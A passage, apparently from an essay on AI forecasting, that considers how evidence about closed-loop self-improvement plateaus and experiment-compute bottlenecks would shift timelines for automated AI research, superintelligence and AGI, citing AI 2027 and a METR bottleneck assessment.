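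If closed loops always plateau, AI would need outside feedback in law, management or medicine, and some of it would take years to arrive. Forecasts in which AI masters every field soon after it automates AI research should then move the most. *AI 2027*, for example, puts less than a year between fully automated coding and superintelligence. The date for automated AI research could stay the same while the date for superintelligence in every field moved later. The AGI forecasts should also move later, but probably not by much, since experts who expect AGI around 2050 are presumably not counting on rapid closed-loop improvement.

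The opposite finding, that a closed loop kept improving for many rounds in fields without reliable outside checks, would matter more. It would remove one of the main reasons to expect slow progress in those fields, and forecasts for 2050 should then move much earlier.

Evidence about experiments would change the short forecasts more than a proof about closed loops would. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it changed its view of individual bottlenecks several times as it learned more. If experiment compute turned out to limit research, the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 should move later, however good AI became at judging its own work.
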